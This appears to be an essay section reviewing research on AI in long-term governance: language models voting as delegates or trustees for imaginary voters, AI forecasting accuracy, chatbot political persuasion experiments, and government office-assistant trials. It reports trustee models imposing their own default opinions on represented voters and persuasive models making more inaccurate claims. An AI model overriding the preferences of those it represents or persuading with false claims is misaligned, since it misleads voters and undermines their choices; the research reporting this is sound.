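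### Advice that looks further ahead

An AI system that represents a voter could be what political theorists call a delegate, which votes as she would, or a trustee, which votes for whatever it judges to be in her interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two roles using language models.

GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. Four models then voted on each person's behalf on 15 policies, each worded in two opposite ways. Experts broadly agree on five of the policies, such as requiring vaccination for school. The other ten, such as raising the minimum wage, are contested.

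As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well off the person would be if the policy passed and if it failed, on a scale from 0 to 100. In one version it gave separate scores for the short and long term, which a formula then combined:

score = (1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score

Here w is the weight on the long term, and the trustee votes for whichever outcome scores higher. Maria, one of the imaginary voters, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. Acting as her delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. Acting as her trustee, it scored passing the policy at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and rejecting it at 75 and 50. The weighted totals are 55 + 15w for passing it and 75 − 25w for rejecting it, so the trustee votes yes when w is above one half.

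In another version, the model scored six five-year periods, and each period counted for a fixed fraction of the one before. If that fraction is 0.5, the benefits a flood defence brings fifteen years from now count an eighth as much as immediate ones, and if it is 0.9, they count 73 percent as much.

On contested policies, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default position, the answer it gives when it isn't representing anyone. Agreement with the default rose from 57 to 72 percent for Claude Sonnet and from 63 to 83 percent for GPT-4o. The defaults leaned liberal, so the change was much larger for Republican profiles, whose agreement rose from 19 to 62 percent, than for Democratic profiles, whose agreement fell from 92 to 86 percent. Agreement also rose much more for people earning under $50,000 than for those earning over $100,000.

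Trustees generally moved closer to the experts on the policies where experts agree. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from about 75 percent of profiles to nearly 100 percent. Fulay and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, because trustees make better decisions where experts agree but impose the model's opinions where experts disagree.

The evidence that trustees impose the model's opinions is stronger than the evidence that they make better decisions. On the five consensus policies, the models' defaults almost always matched the experts' view, so a model that imposed its own opinions would have produced the same shift. A better test would use questions where experts agree but the model's default is wrong.

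Some of the trustee votes were also inconsistent. Claude Haiku, one of the smaller models, supported a government pension for everyone over 65 on behalf of every profile. Yet in 72 percent of cases it also supported the opposite statement, that people should earn their pensions individually. The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask them whether the trustee had understood their interests.

The weight w may be the most relevant part of this experiment for a government, because somebody has to choose it. The same model gave short-sighted or far-sighted answers depending on that choice. This fits the idea that obedient AI would be about as patient as whoever directs it. A party worried about the next election could set w to zero.

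### Forecasts over months and decades

Advice about the long term also depends on forecasts. On questions that resolve within months, AI is now about as accurate as professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to rule out chance. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The best individual people still had an edge, as four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

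Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs these tournaments, compared the teams on 99 questions in the spring. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, or whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Accuracy on such short-term questions would be useful to a government planning an election campaign, but a decision about whether to build flood defences depends on what will happen over the next fifty years.

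Suppose one forecaster thinks a river has a 1 percent chance of a serious flood each year, and another thinks it is 2 percent. Over three months, the first expects a flood with a probability of about 0.25 percent and the second with about 0.5 percent. There will probably be no flood, and both will look accurate. Even 100 such rivers, flooding independently, would produce an average of only a quarter or half of a flood in that time. But the chance of at least one flood in T years is

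1 − (1 − annual chance)ᵀ

Over fifty years, the first forecaster's estimate implies a chance of about 40 percent, and the second's about 64 percent. The difference could determine whether the defences are worth building, but a three-month tournament would rarely show which forecaster was right. The annual chance may also change as the climate warms or people build upstream, and a short test cannot capture that either.

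Researchers running an ideal experiment on long-range forecasting would have to wait at least ten years for each result, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. They could instead test AI on old questions whose answers are now known, but a model trained on recent text may have learned the answers in training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call this temporal leakage and warn that it takes many forms. They add that good test results may not carry over to real forecasting.

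In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues checked forecasts that human experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions included which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and which countries' borders would change.

One way to score such forecasts is to pair a country where the event happened with one where it didn't, and measure how often the forecaster gave the first a higher probability. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which discusses the same research, reports that specialists scored 0.97 on nuclear weapons even 25 years ahead, while non-specialists scored 0.89. Border changes were harder to predict, and specialists did no better than non-specialists.

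This is good evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible. However, Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they had few participants. The score also measures only whether forecasters ranked the risks correctly, so a forecaster who doubled every probability could get the same score. A correct ranking would be enough to decide which flood wall to repair first, but not how much to spend on walls.

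There is no comparable record for AI. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) tested how well language models forecast data series, giving some of them only the past values. Over short horizons, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 beat a simple method that repeats the last season's values, but GPT-5.6 Sol did about 7 percent worse than that method over medium horizons and 5 percent worse over long ones. Specialised forecasting models beat the simple method at every horizon, so AI can keep its advantage over longer horizons. But forecasts of data series are easier to test than forecasts of a policy's effects, because each series supplies many outcomes to check.

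Some of AI's forecasting accuracy may also come from market prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters on another test. Good Judgment, a firm that sells human forecasts, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from July 2024. It also describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market's forecasts of Federal Reserve decisions but relied heavily on market prices to do so. The firm has a commercial reason to doubt AI, but its second objection matters for long-term policy because no market prices the chance that a particular flood wall will hold in 2041.

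For now, the best evidence that AI can forecast well is over the short periods that matter most for winning the next election. Long before anyone knows whether AI can help governments plan for 2060, they could be using it to choose when to announce a tax cut.

### How much chatbots change political opinions

Voters would also have to believe a forecast before they rewarded a government for acting on it. The largest study of AI persuasion, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that a short conversation can change political opinions considerably. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point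 scale before and after.

On average across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position, compared with a control group. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained among the participants who were contacted again.

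If the effects of other conversations fade at the same rate, a 9-point shift in a voter's view a month before an election would shrink to less than 4 points by polling day. A campaign would therefore gain most by persuading people in the last few weeks. This would favour the end of a term even if voters did not already use the end heuristic.

The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced a change of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. A government might therefore gain less than people fear from knowing voters' personal details.

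AI was often less accurate when it was more persuasive. When researchers told GPT-4o to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that AI designed for maximum persuasion would move people by about 16 points, but that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

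These experiments measured opinions about issues, and a change in those opinions may not change anyone's vote. Hause Lin and colleagues measured support for candidates in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. Before the 2024 election, about 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. On a 100-point scale, the chatbot for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and the one for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, voters moved about 10 points towards the candidate they had opposed. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans already had firm views of two familiar candidates.

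Lin and colleagues found larger effects for chatbots than other studies usually find for video advertisements. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared the two directly and found them about equally persuasive. The study randomly assigned 5,267 people to talk to a chatbot, watch a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds, or do neither. The topics were immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. This is a fairer comparison than one between separate studies, though it covers only three issues and one chatbot model.

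*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with people in written conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI was more persuasive than even the experts. This is consistent with the result for campaign videos, because debaters who have to type lose much of what makes them effective in person.

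Outside an experiment, few people may want to argue with a chatbot about politics for nine minutes. Suppose one voter in twenty does, and the conversation changes the votes of 4 percent of them. The party the chatbot argues for would gain 0.2 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close election. The gain could be much larger if people consulted the same chatbot every day for other reasons and it favoured one side.

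### When persuasion can replace results

Even a small effect could change how governments compete if it is cheap enough to produce. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who can pay to change public opinion. In each period, circumstances determine which of two policies the leader wants, and the leader can adopt it only if at least half of the public supports it. Changing support from p to p′ costs c(p′ − p), which rises faster than the size of the change because each further group of people is harder to convince.

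For example, suppose the cost of persuasion rises with the square of the change in public support, and a change of 20 percentage points costs as much as the policy is worth to the leader. A leader who thinks only about the present will then win over the public for a policy with 35 percent support, but not for one with 25 percent. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, the leader can afford a change of 40 points, enough to raise support for a policy from 10 percent to 50 percent.

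A leader who thinks ahead has an additional reason to influence opinion. Suppose 60 percent of people support the policy the leader wants now, but there is an even chance that the leader will want the other policy next time. The leader doesn't need to persuade anyone today, but if both periods matter equally, the leader does better by reducing support to about 57 percent, because changing course later will then take less persuasion. Kunievsky calls this a "polarization pull" because it moves the public towards an even split.

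The pull toward division can weaken or reverse when two rival parties alternate in power, because each wants to move opinion so far in its own direction that the other cannot afford to move it back. Cheaper persuasion may therefore make the public either more divided or more united.

The model works the same way for selfish and public-spirited leaders. A leader who wanted flood defences could use cheap persuasion to win over a sceptical public. This would help with one of the main obstacles to long-term investment, which is that its costs come early.

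However, leaders in Kunievsky's model need public support for their policies but do not have to win re-election on their results. When leaders do have to win re-election, persuasion becomes an alternative to governing well. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in disaster relief. Suppose it costs $10 to get a voter into a conversation with a chatbot, and 4 percent of those voters switch sides. Each vote would then cost $250. Even if the real cost were many times higher, persuasion would still be a cheaper way to win votes than disaster relief.

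Voters' own experience limits how far persuasion can replace real results. A government will struggle to convince a worker that it cut her taxes if her payslip shows that it didn't. But a flood wall may go untested for fifteen years, and until then a government can win as many votes by convincing people that the wall is sound as by building a sound one. Persuasion can therefore replace results most easily where voters cannot check them, as with much long-term investment.

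Persuasion could also help a government that has built a good wall, by telling people what the wall protects. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inventing facts didn't make the models more persuasive, but those models could usually draw on real evidence for their side. Nobody has tested whether AI can persuade voters that a government has done something it hasn't, or how quickly an opposition party's AI could undo the effect.

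### What governments measure when they use AI

Official evaluations of AI in public administration mostly cover office assistants that draft emails and summarise documents. These assistants are far less capable than the AI a government could direct in future, but the evaluations show which benefits governments have chosen to measure.

In the largest of three evaluations published in 2025, Britain's Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months in late 2024. Users reported that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, and many of the users liked Copilot, which may have influenced their estimates.

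The state of Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to about 175 employees and reported that they saved an average of 95 minutes on each day they used it. The employees estimated the time saved themselves, and the average leaves out days when they did not find the tool useful.

Britain's Department for Business and Trade ran a three-month trial with 1,000 Copilot licences, in which it observed people doing set tasks with and without the assistant. People using Copilot summarised reports faster and better, but analysed spreadsheet data more slowly and less accurately. The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made it more productive, although it had collected little data on this.

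All three evaluations measured time saved over a period of months. Only the business department compared the quality of people's work, and none tracked later effects on the public, such as whether people got correct decisions sooner or public works lasted longer.

This may have nothing to do with elections. Any organisation testing new software will probably start by asking whether it saves time, and a three-month trial cannot measure results that take ten years. But if governments keep judging AI mainly by hours saved, they will have little idea whether it is helping with long-term work. The figure of 26 minutes saved would have been the same whether civil servants spent the time checking flood defences or preparing a pre-election announcement.
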